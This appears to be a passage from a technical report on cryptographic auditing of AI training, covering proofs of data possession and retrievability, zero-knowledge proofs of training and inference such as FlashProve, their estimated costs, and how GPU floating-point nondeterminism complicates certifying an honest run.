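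*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) starts from a simple check. Before uploading a file, the customer hashes it together with a secret key and keeps the result. Later, the customer reveals the key and asks the server for the same hash. The server needs the file to compute the hash, but it must read the whole file for every check, and each key works only once.

### Tags, a challenge and a combined answer

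In the same year, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, introduced a check in which the server reads only a random sample of the file. The client cuts the file into blocks and treats each block as a large number. It then uses a secret key to compute a tag for each block:

Tᵢ = (hᵢ · g^bᵢ)^d mod N

Here bᵢ is the block, hᵢ is a hash of its position and a secret value, g is a public number, N is the product of two secret primes, and d is a secret exponent. The client uploads the blocks and tags and keeps only its keys.

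To test the server, the client picks random positions and gives each one a random weight aᵢ. The server multiplies each requested block by its weight and adds the results to get M = Σ aᵢbᵢ. It also raises each block's tag to the power of that block's weight and multiplies the results together. Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so this gives a single tag for M. The client uses its keys to remove d and the position hashes from the combined tag, which leaves g^M. It then mixes in a new random number for each test, hashes the result, and compares it with a hash that the server computed from the blocks.

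Shacham and Waters, in *Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, published in 2008, have a version with simpler arithmetic. The tag is a secret number times the block, plus a secret pad for that position, all modulo a prime. Let the secret number be 7 and the prime 101:

| Position | Block | Pad | Tag = 7 × block + pad (mod 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 9 | 50 | 12 |
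| 4 | 30 | 64 | 72 |

The client asks for blocks 1 and 3 with weights 2 and 5. The server returns the combined block, 2 × 12 + 5 × 9 = 69, and the combined tag, 2 × 3 + 5 × 12 = 66. The client computes 7 × 69 + 2 × 20 + 5 × 50 = 773, which is 66 modulo 101. This matches the tag, so the client accepts. If the server had lost block 3 and guessed 10, the combined block would be 74 and the client would get 0 instead of 66. To hide the error, the server would have to adjust the tag by a multiple of the secret number, which it doesn't know.

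Ateniese and colleagues also proposed a faster version that sets every weight to 1 instead of using random weights. A server could then store sums of blocks instead of the blocks themselves, and they acknowledged that this version proves possession only of the sum of the requested blocks. They estimated that, with typical settings, a server would need to store about 10¹⁴⁰ sums to pass every time. Shacham and Waters replied with an attack that lets a server pass almost 9% of the time in a very similar scheme, using no more storage than the file. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, the 2011 journal version, answers that the attack does not directly apply to its scheme if the client always requests an odd number of blocks, but it does not rule out other attacks.

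The full scheme needs little storage or communication. For a 4-gigabyte file in a million blocks, the tags take up 128 megabytes, the client stores about 3 kilobytes, and the challenge and response are under 200 bytes each. Tags of the same size for each of Llama 3's 1.9 billion training sequences would take up about 240 gigabytes, and the messages would hardly grow.

### How many checks are enough?

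Suppose the server has lost a fraction f of the blocks. A random check lands on an intact block with probability 1 − f. If the client makes k independent checks, it misses the loss only when all of them land on intact blocks, which happens with probability

(1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the blocks are lost and the client makes 460 checks, the chance that it misses the loss is 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0098, so it detects the loss with a probability of just over 99%. The client needs the same 460 checks whether the file has ten thousand blocks or ten billion. It does slightly better if it never picks the same block twice, which lowers the chance of a miss to about 0.88% when 100 of 10,000 blocks are lost.

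Solving for k gives the number of checks for any loss, roughly 4.6/f for 99% detection:

| Share of blocks missing or altered | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 4.6 million |

A small fraction of a frontier dataset is still a lot of text. One percent of Llama 3's training data is 19 million sequences, or 156 billion tokens. If a fault affected one sequence in a million, or 1,900 in total, an auditor would need to check 4.6 million sequences to be 99% sure of finding it. To find a single altered sequence with the same confidence, the auditor would have to check 99% of the dataset.

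The formula also assumes that the server can't predict the positions and that the client treats a refusal to answer as a failure. Otherwise, the server could keep only the blocks it expected to need, or go offline whenever a challenge hit a missing one.

### Recovering the whole file

For many files, even a small loss matters. Shacham and Waters give the example of a compressed file that becomes useless when its compression tables are lost. They argue that customers need a stronger guarantee, a *proof of retrievability*: if a server passes the test, an algorithm can reconstruct the entire file just by querying that server. This resembles knowledge soundness in a training proof.

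An error-correcting code adds redundant blocks to the file so that the client can rebuild it from only some of them. Suppose the code doubles the size of the file and lets the client rebuild it from any half of the blocks. The client can then repair small losses that random checks might miss. To destroy any data, the server must lose more than half of the blocks, which gives each check a better than even chance of finding a missing one. Shacham and Waters calculate that 22 checks are enough if the client accepts an error rate of one in a million.

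Codes that cover a whole large file are slow, so practical systems encode the file in small segments. A server that knew which blocks belonged together could then ruin a segment by deleting only a few of its blocks. Ateniese and colleagues added codes to their scheme in the journal version, and they shuffle and encrypt the redundant blocks to prevent this attack. With reasonable settings, this lowered the attack's chance of success from about 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰.

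Juels and Kaliski combine an error-correcting code with a different kind of check. The client encrypts the file and hides random blocks, called sentinels, among the real ones. The server can't tell them apart. Later, the client names the positions of some sentinels and asks for their values. A server that has damaged three bits will probably pass, but the code repairs the damage. A server that has damaged 20% of the file has a one in five chance of failing on each sentinel, and would pass a check of a hundred sentinels about twice in ten billion attempts. In a typical setup, the sentinels make up 2% of the stored file, and the file grows by about 15% overall. The client can use each sentinel only once, which limits the number of audits. The tags of Ateniese and colleagues and of Shacham and Waters have no such limit.

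An AI auditor might need retrievability if the developer had to keep its training data for a later investigation. Error correction wouldn't help find forbidden data, because a developer who included them would have encoded them with everything else.

### Hiding the data from the auditor

In the basic version of provable data possession, only someone with the client's secret key can check the answer, so an outside auditor needs a version that anyone can check. Ateniese and colleagues offered one in 2007, after correcting an error in its security proof by limiting block size. In this version, the server sends M, the weighted sum of the blocks, instead of a hash. Shacham and Waters also have a public version in which the server returns the sum.

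*Privacy-Preserving Public Auditing for Secure Cloud Storage* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2009) showed that an auditor can use these sums to work out the data. In the example above, the auditor learned that 2 × block 1 + 5 × block 3 = 69. If it asks about the same two blocks again with weights 1 and 1, it learns that they add to 21. Solving the two equations gives the original blocks, 12 and 9. For 460 blocks, the auditor needs 460 challenges with different weights.

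To prevent this, Wang and colleagues have the server mask the sum. The server picks a random number r, commits to it with a value R, and hashes R to get a multiplier γ. It then sends r + γM instead of M. With r = 40 and γ = 3, it would send 40 + 3 × 69 = 247, or 45 modulo 101. The auditor can use R to account for r in its check without learning r. Because the server picks a new r each time, the auditor can no longer collect equations and solve them.

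But the server still sends the combined tag unmasked, so an auditor can use it to test guesses about public web pages, as with a plain hash. The auditor computes the weighted sum of the guessed blocks and checks it against the tag with the ordinary public equation. Wang and colleagues separately discuss a zero-knowledge version of their protocol, which is the minimum an auditor of training data would need.

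### From stored data to training data

These storage schemes assume an honest data owner and a possibly dishonest server. If the developer colludes with the provider, the tags don't prove that either of them holds the data, because anyone who knows the secret numbers can pass the check without it. In the example, the developer could invent a combined block of 1, compute 7 × 1 + 2 × 20 + 5 × 50 = 297, and send 297 modulo 101, which is 95, as the combined tag. The auditor would accept it, although the developer never opened the file. The auditor can't make the tags itself without reading the data, so it needs a commitment that involves no secret key, such as a Merkle root, and a proof that the developer knows items that match it.

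Even then, the auditor would know only that the data are on a disk. The provider could store the declared dataset and train on another one. Proof that the run used the declared data would be stronger evidence, but it wouldn't rule out the use of other data as well. Even if the declared data went into every step, the auditor still wouldn't know what the data contained. Sharma (2026) points out in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* that a company could commit to stolen records and produce a valid proof that it trained on them.

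### Tying each batch to the committed data

To connect the stored data to the training run, the developer has to fix the dataset and the order in which the run will use it in advance. It publishes a Merkle root over the training sequences, each at a numbered position, and a random seed that determines how a standard program will shuffle them.

Suppose there are eight sequences, at positions 0 to 7, and each training step uses two. The seed shuffles them into the order 6, 1, 4, 7, 3, 0, 2, 5. The auditor can run the same shuffle, so it knows that step 3 must use positions 3 and 0. The developer feeds those two sequences and their Merkle paths into the training proof as private inputs, so the auditor never sees the text. The proof must show that both paths lead to the published root from the right positions, and that the step computed its gradient from only these two sequences.

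The developer could swap in another sequence only by finding two sequences with the same hash. It can't skip or repeat a sequence either, because the order is fixed. If every step from the initial weights to the final ones has such a proof, the auditor knows that no other data entered that chain, though the developer might still have trained another model on other data. Proof-of-training-data protocols check the same link by re-running parts of the training instead of using such proofs.

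If the developer proves only a random sample of steps, the spot-check formula applies again. Llama 3's run had about 1.15 million steps. Checking 460 of them would very probably catch a developer who used undeclared data in 1% of the steps. But a developer could put 1.6 billion undeclared tokens into 100 steps, and 460 checks would find at least one of those steps only about 4% of the time.

The developer should not choose the seed that sets the order of the training examples. That order affects the resulting model, so a developer could try many seeds and keep the one whose result it liked best. In ZkAudit, the protocol described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), the developer first publishes a commitment to every example, sorted by value so that it can't choose the list's order. Only then does a public source of random numbers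 set the training order. The developer proves the training one batch at a time.

Opening the batches would add little computation to a frontier proof. A batch of 16 million tokens holds about 2,000 sequences, each with a path of 31 hashes, so the proof for one step would have to cover about 62,000 path hashes and the hashing of the sequences themselves. Proving the step's training arithmetic, about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, is much harder. The developer could avoid most of the path hashes by storing the sequences in training order, because each batch would then form one branch of the tree and need only one path to the root. But the developer would also have to prove that it had shuffled the sequences according to the seed.

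### Proving more about the data

ZkAudit has a second stage for questions about what the dataset contains. A user sends a program, for example one that searches for a copyrighted work. The developer runs it on the committed data and proves that the output is correct, and the user learns only the output. How useful the output is depends on how well the program recognises what it searches for. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that their protocol does not protect against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the data before the developer commits to them.

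*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) adds more information to the commitment. The developer commits to a manifest that lists the data sources, their licences, the preprocessing, and quotas for how much each pass through the data may draw from each source. The proof then shows that the sampled batches complied with the quotas. A second mode hides which items the developer sampled. Such a manifest would suit real runs better than a bare root, because real runs mix sources in planned proportions. An auditor can confirm that a batch came from a source labelled "licensed", but not that the licence is genuine, because the manifest records only the developer's own claims about licences.

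The protocol covers only LoRA, a restricted form of fine-tuning, and the starting weights must be public. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of narrow matrices beside each large one. Akgül and colleagues tested matrices with widths, or ranks, of 8 and 16. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Proving one step at 2,048 tokens took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes, and checking it took less than 0.2 seconds. The training had to use simplified arithmetic, which raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2 to 3%.

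At that speed, a single prover would need 220 to 415 days to prove as many steps as Llama 3's run had. Each step in Llama 3's run used nearly 8,000 times as many tokens and updated all the weights.

Sharma's protocol, from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, deals with the stolen records. A bank suspects that a company has trained a model on its customer data, but can't show the records to an auditor without breaching its customers' privacy again. Before the training, the bank publishes a commitment to its records, and the company publishes one to its training set. Afterwards, the company proves that it performed each training step correctly on the committed data. The bank then proves, for each record in the company's commitment, whether that record is also in its own set. It uses a *zero-knowledge set*, which lets its owner prove whether an item is in the set without revealing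 anything else about the set. In Sharma's tests, the auditor identified every record that came from the bank and flagged no others.

The tests used linear and logistic regressions with up to 23 input features (about two dozen weights), trained on at most 256 records at a time. Even for models this small, proving a step took about 3 seconds, checking it took half a second, and the proof was about 80 kilobytes. Each membership check added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds. For 1.9 billion training sequences, the membership checks alone would produce 38 terabytes and take about 99 days on one machine. The protocol also makes the model's weights public, which a frontier developer would not accept.

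The company commits to its data twice, once by column for the training proof and once by row for the comparison with the bank's records. Sharma points out that nothing in the protocol forces the two commitments to describe the same data. A dishonest company could commit to the stolen records by column and to harmless ones by row, and pass both checks. Sharma assumes this does not happen and calls closing the gap the most important next step.

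The design has two other limits. A match shows that a record was in the company's training set but not that any training step used it, because the bank's proofs cover every record in the company's commitment and the batches stay hidden. The comparison also finds only exact copies, since changing one digit in a customer's record gives it a different commitment. Text would be harder still to match, because the same book cut into sequences at different points would produce no matches.

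## What can zero-knowledge proofs of training show today, and at what cost?

Sharma's protocol took about 3 seconds to prove one training step for a model with two dozen weights. Llama 3.1 405B has about 17 billion times as many. Other researchers have proved training steps for networks with millions of weights. In November 2026, Anthropic released a system that proves inference, but not training, for a model with 400 billion weights.

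### The statement to prove

In 2023 Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, set out what such a proof should guarantee. The auditor holds the declared procedure, the shuffling seed and three commitments: c_D to the dataset, c₀ to the starting weights and c_T to the weights after T steps. The developer claims to know a dataset D, random strings r, and a full sequence of weights w and optimiser states s such that

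Com(D, r_D) = c_D

Com(w₀, s₀, r₀) = c₀

(wₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = U(wₜ, sₜ, ∇L(wₜ, Bₜ)) for every t from 0 to T − 1

Com(w_T, s_T, r_T) = c_T

Com is the commitment function, U is the declared update rule, and Bₜ is the batch that the seed picks from D at step t. "Know" refers to knowledge soundness, which means that an algorithm able to rewind a convincing prover and question it repeatedly could extract D and the whole sequence of weights.

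Nearly all the computation is in the third line. For Llama 3, that line represents about 1.15 million equations, most of which cover about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each.

Garg and colleagues also give the verifier the architecture, batch size, learning rate and number of steps, some of which a developer may prefer to keep secret. The commitment to the final weights is also useful after training, because a later proof of inference can refer to it, which would show that the model serving customers is the one from the declared run.

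### Fractions in a field of whole numbers

The proof systems described so far use whole numbers modulo a prime, while a neural network uses fractions. The usual solution is fixed-point arithmetic, in which the developer multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds the result. With a scale of 16, a weight of 1.25 becomes 20 and an input of 0.6875 becomes 11. A negative number is represented by subtracting its absolute value from the prime, so with a prime of 101, −3 becomes 98.

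Multiplication changes the scale. The product of 20 and 11 is 220, which represents 0.859 at a scale of 256. To return to a scale of 16, the prover has to divide 220 by 16 and drop the remainder, and no short formula of additions and multiplications does that. So the prover does the division outside the circuit and supplies the quotient, 13, and the remainder, 12. The circuit checks that

220 = 16 × 13 + 12

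and that the remainder is between 0 and 15. Without the second check, the prover could claim a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 188, and in this way get almost any answer it liked. To pass the check, it writes the remainder in binary as 1100 and shows that each digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. Four binary digits cannot represent a number above 15.

One multiplication therefore requires six extra values and several extra equations. A prover can save work by adding up a whole row of products and rounding only the total, but Garg and colleagues still list the mismatch between real numbers and field arithmetic as one of the main reasons ordinary SNARKs are too slow for training.

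### Activations and softmax

Comparisons are just as awkward, because numbers modulo a prime have no natural order. A network makes a comparison every time it applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. SafetyNets avoided the problem by squaring each number instead. Sun, Bai and colleagues, in *zkDL*, kept ReLU and had the prover supply two helper values for each input Z: its absolute value Z′, and a sign S that is 0 if Z is negative and 1 otherwise. Let A be the output, G_A the gradient that arrives from the next layer during the backward pass, and G_Z the gradient that ReLU passes back. The circuit checks that

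Z = Z′ · (2S − 1)

A = Z′ · S

G_Z = G_A · S

If Z is −3 and G_A is 7, the helpers Z′ and S are 3 and 0, so the output and the returned gradient are both zero. If Z is 5, the helpers are 5 and 1, and the gradient of 7 passes through unchanged. The verifier can test all three equations at once by choosing a random r, multiplying the second equation by r and the third by r², and adding all three. The prover must also show that S is 0 or 1 and that Z′ is in the non-negative range. Otherwise it could claim that the absolute value of −3 is −3.

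Language models add a harder function. Attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another, uses softmax to turn a list of scores x into positive shares that add up to 1:

shareᵢ = e^xᵢ / Σⱼ e^xⱼ

The exponential is not a polynomial, so provers commonly use a *lookup table*. Both parties agree in advance on a public table that lists every permitted input with its rounded output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table.

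Suppose each pair has been packed into a single number, the table contains 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the prover used 3, 3 and 5. It commits to how often it used each entry. The verifier then picks a random r and checks that

1/(r + 3) + 1/(r + 3) + 1/(r + 5) = 0/(r + 1) + 2/(r + 3) + 1/(r + 5) + 0/(r + 7)

If the prover had used 4, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(r + 4), and no set of counts on the right could make the two sides equal except at a few values of r. Sumcheck can verify both sums, so the prover avoids a separate check for every binary digit.

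A lookup table of exponentials for 24-bit inputs would need 16.8 million entries. But e^(a+b) equals e^a times e^b, so the prover can split each input into two 12-bit halves and look them up in two tables of 4,096 entries each. zkLLM, a 2024 system for proving language-model inference, uses this method. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters.

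Training with the AdamW optimiser also requires square roots and divisions. The prover can again supply each answer for the circuit to check. For the square root of 30, rounded down, the prover supplies 5, and the circuit checks that 30 is at least 5² (25) and less than 6² (36). This method works for almost any function, but the prover has to commit to every value it supplies.

### Early proofs of training

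When Garg and colleagues started their work, SNARKs gave short proofs but were slow, and most had to keep a record of the entire computation in memory. An earlier attempt to prove the training of a linear model had run out of memory at 2,000 data points.

The alternative was MPC-in-the-head, in which the prover splits its secret numbers into random-looking shares and simulates several parties computing on them together. The prover commits to each party's record, and the verifier opens a few at random to check that they agree. The opened shares reveal nothing about the secrets, but they may expose an inconsistency if the prover cheated. Rounding takes little work because the parties can add a random mask to a number, reveal the result, drop its last digits and then correct for the mask. However, the proof is as large as the computation.

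Garg and colleagues used this technique for the rounding and SNARK methods for the additions and multiplications. They tested the combination on logistic regression, a simple model that sorts records into two classes by weighing their features. The dataset was 4 gigabytes, with 262,144 records of 1,024 features each. The prover took 3,690 seconds to check the data and another 518 to prove the training, and the verifier took less than half a minute. The proof was under 350 megabytes, including an estimate for a preparatory phase that the researchers did not time.

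The training itself took about one second, and the proof took roughly 4,200 times as long. In the 128-bit field that the protocol requires, the same training took 11.5 seconds, and the proof took about 370 times as long as that. Much of the overhead therefore comes from switching to arithmetic that processors handle less efficiently, before any proving begins.

zkDL, also from 2023, was a large step up in model size. Sun and colleagues proved training steps for an eight-layer network with over 10 million parameters, which learned to classify small photographs in batches of 64. Their GPU program needed less than a second per step.

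Much of that speed comes from a side effect of the ReLU method. Because the prover commits to the values on both sides of every ReLU, the proof no longer has to follow the layers in order. The prover can stack the same kind of matrix product from many layers and training steps and prove them all in a single sumcheck. Stacking N products adds only about log N rounds. A long chain of steps, which GKR handles poorly, becomes a short and very wide circuit. The prover must still process and commit to all the stacked values, so stacking reduces the proof's size much more than the prover's work.

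Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues published in 2024, instead used recursive composition, so the developer can stop after any step and have one short proof of all the training so far. In a test on VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters, each step took about 15 minutes to prove with a batch size of 16. The proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps it covered. That size and checking time would suit an auditor, but at 15 minutes a step, a run with as many steps as Llama 3's would take 33 years to prove, even with a model this small.

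Kaizen and zkDL are hard to compare directly because VGG-11 reuses each weight at many positions in an image, so it does more arithmetic per weight.

In 2025 VeriLoRA proved training steps on a model with 13 billion parameters, taking about 250 seconds per step. It covers only LoRA fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights frozen. The prover can therefore commit to those weights once for all steps and skip the matrix product that would compute their gradients, which is one of the two large products in the backward pass. Pretraining updates all the weights at every step, so the prover can't use either shortcut.

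### FlashProve

Most of the recent progress has been in proving inference. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that such proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than inference itself, but that the gap has been closing over the past two years. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3. Verification took 1 to 3.7 seconds.

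Anthropic's FlashProve, released on 2 November 2026, is much faster and works on a far larger model. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token.

The provider first commits to the weights. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), this takes about 39 minutes on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. For each request, the prover records the computation, including matrix products, roundings and nonlinear functions, and proves that every operation followed the rules and used the committed weights. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes. The client can check it on an ordinary processor in 17 seconds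 with 24 threads, or 21 seconds with one.

FlashProve uses familiar techniques and, like the methods of Kilian and Micali, turns an interactive protocol into a short proof by hashing. One inference takes about 2,000 sumchecks, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), and the commitments rely on a hash function called BLAKE2. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the proofs should withstand quantum computers, which could break the commitments in zkDL.

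Three choices account for much of the speed. The prover works only on the experts that ran, and separately proves that the model chose the right ones. In each mixture-of-experts layer of Maverick, these are one expert out of 128, plus one that every token shares. The proof hides which experts ran, but not the architecture. The prover also handles requests in batches, so that the requests share part of the work. A single proof took about 58 seconds, while a batch of 24 took 223, according to the news report *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026). That raised the rate from about 18 to 110 tokens per second. Finally, the prover keeps the 232 gigabytes of weights in the host computer's memory and moves them through the GPU a section at a time, so one GPU is enough.

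The rate of 110 is based on all 1,024 tokens in the window, although each proof in the main test checked only the token that followed the prompt. Sun reports that checking every token of a reply did not measurably change the proving time. Counting all the tokens is reasonable for a training estimate because a training step computes a loss at every position.

Anthropic compared this with vLLM, a popular program for running models, on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took 72 times as long as processing the same prompts in vLLM, and 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested. Prompt processing is a more useful comparison here than the slower, token-by-token generation of text because, like the forward pass of training, it handles many tokens at once.

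### Integers, Lean and what remains unchecked

FlashProve proves the computation of an integer-only model, converted from a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights. Integer arithmetic gives the same result on every machine, so the prover and verifier never disagree about rounding. But vLLM ran the model in 8-bit floating point, so the proof does not cover the computation it performed, and the two versions can give different answers. GPUs also train in floating point, so a proof about integer arithmetic does not establish exactly what the provider's machines computed.

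The prototype has other restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026). It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and supports only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Most services instead choose at random among likely tokens. The proof also arrives after the reply, so a customer might act on a tampered answer before learning that the check failed.

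FlashProve's security argument has unusually strong support because its main guarantees have machine-checked proofs in the language Lean. Claude, Anthropic's own model, did much of the work, and the team wrote the proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). The proofs cover completeness, soundness and zero knowledge, as well as a slow reference verifier that accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. A fast C++ verifier agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof.

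But the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, and Pogorelec notes that someone has to check this by reading the Lean statements by hand. None of the prover is formally verified. This is a small concern for an auditor, since a faulty prover cannot make a sound verifier accept a false statement. The developer has more reason to worry, because a bug in the prover could leak information about the weights, and a theorem about the protocol would not prevent that.

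### What training would add

FlashProve has not proved a backward pass, which accounts for two thirds of the arithmetic in a training run. Most of that arithmetic is the same kind of matrix multiplication as in the forward pass, so sumcheck should handle it about as well. zkDL and Kaizen have both proved backward passes on small networks.

Numerical precision could be a bigger obstacle. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. AdamW typically changes a weight by about the learning rate in one step, and Meta's learning rate for Llama 3 405B peaked at 8 × 10⁻⁵. At 4 bits, almost every change that small would round to zero and the model would never learn. A proof of training therefore needs much more precise weights, which require larger integers and more range checks.

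The weights also change at every training step, so each step needs a new commitment, whereas FlashProve commits once and reuses the commitment for millions of requests. At 39 minutes each, 1.15 million commitments would take about 750,000 GPU-hours, or 3% of the roughly 26 million GPU-hours in Llama 3's run. Storing each weight and AdamW's two running averages at 32 bits would make the committed data 24 times larger and raise the total to around 70% of the run's GPU-hours. Even that would add only about 1% to a proof that takes 70 times as much computing as the run.

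The auditor would struggle to store and check all the proofs. Llama 3's training data, split into windows of 1,024 tokens, would need about 15 billion proofs. At 19 megabytes each, they would fill nearly 290 petabytes, and checking them one at a time on a 24-thread processor would take over 8,000 years. The developer would have to combine the proofs, either by stacking operations, as zkDL does, or by recursion, as Kaizen does. FlashProve's measured overhead does not include this step.

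### The price of proving every operation

The following figures are estimates, calculated by assuming that proving a FLOP of training costs as much as proving a FLOP of inference did in FlashProve's test, and that a $100 million training run spends all its money on computing.

Proving every operation would cost about $7 billion to $9 billion, or 72 to 94 times the cost of the run. On the cluster that trained Llama 3 in the equivalent of 67 uninterrupted days, the proof would take 13 to 17 years. The developer could finish sooner by keeping checkpoints and proving different stretches of the run in parallel, but would need correspondingly more GPUs. These estimates are more likely too low than too high for a system built like FlashProve, given everything that training adds.

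Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead in 2025 at about 5 × 10⁵. At that overhead, the same proof would cost $50 trillion, a large part of the world's annual economic output.

Published timings can produce a number of this size. Llama 3's training GPUs each performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing that by the rate at which a prover gets through the same kind of arithmetic gives a rough overhead for each system:

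| System | Work proved | Time | FLOP proved per second | Implied overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | One training step, 10 million parameters, batch of 64 | 1 second | 4 × 10⁹ | 100,000 |
| zkLLM (2024) | Inference, 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 15 minutes | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 7,000 |
| DeepProve (2026) | Inference, GPT-2 (124 million parameters), 174 tokens | 1 minute | 7 × 10⁸ | 560,000 |
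| VerInf (2026) | Inference, Llama 4 Maverick, 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | 7 × 10⁸ | 600,000 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Inference, Llama 4 Maverick, 110 tokens | 1 second | 4 × 10¹² | 110 |

VerInf, an earlier open-source system, proved the same model as FlashProve. Its proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, so comparing it with a data-centre GPU exaggerates its overhead. The other systems also used different hardware and made different compromises, so the table is accurate only to within a factor of several.

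Even so, 5 × 10⁵ is about right for the slower systems, though it was already pessimistic for the best one in 2024. FlashProve lowers the figure by a factor of more than 5,000, at least for a forward pass in integers. No comparable measurement exists for the backward pass of a large model, so an auditor should treat the $7 billion as a cost the technology might reach, not a current price.

Even after another tenfold improvement, a complete proof would cost seven to nine times as much as the training. A developer could spend far less by proving only a random sample of steps, but the guarantee would be weaker.

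## Why does GPU arithmetic make an honest run hard to certify?

An auditor has to compare the recorded result of each training step it checks with the correct result. Unlike FlashProve's integer arithmetic, the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use for training often gives two honest machines slightly different weights for the same step. A single different bit in the weights changes their whole hash, so an auditor who compared hash commitments could accuse an honest developer of cheating.

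### Three numbers, two sums

Floating point is a binary form of scientific notation that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, a number has eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, the format can represent only even numbers, and the hardware rounds anything else to the nearest one. In a tie, it picks the neighbour whose eighth significant digit is 0.

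Now add 256, 1 and 1. From left to right, 256 + 1 is 257, which rounds to 256, and adding the second 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives a different total:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Both answers follow the rounding rules. GPUs usually add up products in 32 bits, where adding 1 first has no effect at 16,777,216 instead of 256, but smaller rounding errors still affect most long sums.

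Rounding a sum to fewer digits doesn't reliably remove the difference caused by adding the numbers in another order. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, gives an example in which adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32 bits produces about 23.3828144 in one order and 23.3828125 in another. Rounded to 16 bits, these become 23.390625 and 23.375, about 8,000 times further apart. The smaller sum was exactly halfway between two 16-bit numbers and rounded down, while the larger was just above halfway and rounded up.

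### What changes the order

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once. To multiply two matrices, it divides the result into tiles and may also split each long sum among several groups of threads, which then combine their partial sums. If each group adds its partial sum as it finishes, the order of addition depends on timing, including how long each thread waited for memory, so the same GPU can get different results from the same program.

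The software may also use a different kernel, the GPU routine that carries out an operation. As vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* explains, kernels for large batches mainly divide the batch among the processor's cores, while kernels for small batches divide the work within each example. The numbers for one example can therefore depend on how many others the GPU processes with it.

GPU models differ in their number of cores and the size of their memory caches, so they divide the same work differently. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image network on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type matched exactly, but the three types produced different networks, with accuracies of 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%.

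A large run has another source of variation, because its GPUs must also add up results from one another. The order of those additions depends on the route the partial sums take between chips.

The differences also grow, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. In the tests by Srivastava and colleagues, the distance between the weights on different GPU types increased during training.

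### What this does to a proof

In a finite field with a large enough prime, 256 + 1 + 1 is 258 in any order, so the GPU's answer of 256 is wrong. A fixed-point proof therefore verifies a different computation from the one the GPU ran. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this difference acceptable for inference but not for training.

Rounding also defeats Freivalds' test, the quick check of a matrix product with a random vector. Let A be the single row (1, 1), let B have rows (256, 0) and (1, 1), and let the random vector r be (1, 1). In bfloat16, the GPU correctly computes the product C as (256, 1), because 256 + 1 rounds to 256. The test then compares

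A(Br) = 256 + 2 = 258

Cr = 256 + 1 = 256

and rejects a correct product. Exact arithmetic in the test would not help, because C already contains a rounding error. The two sides would be 258 and 257.

The prover could scale every floating-point number up to an exact integer, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that these integers would be too large for their proof system's field, so each operation would take about 121 times as much computation. The prover would also need a separate proof that the GPU had rounded the exact result correctly. Training entirely in 8-bit integers would remove the problem, but as of June 2026 the researchers knew of no frontier model pretrained that way.

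The other possibility is to prove the floating-point arithmetic itself, including every rounding. The prover then has to add the numbers in the same order as the GPU did, so that order must be known and repeatable.

### Forcing the GPU to repeat itself

A developer can choose kernels that always add in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the cost on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, trained on eight H100s that each held a share of the weights:

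| Text length (tokens) | Normal step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

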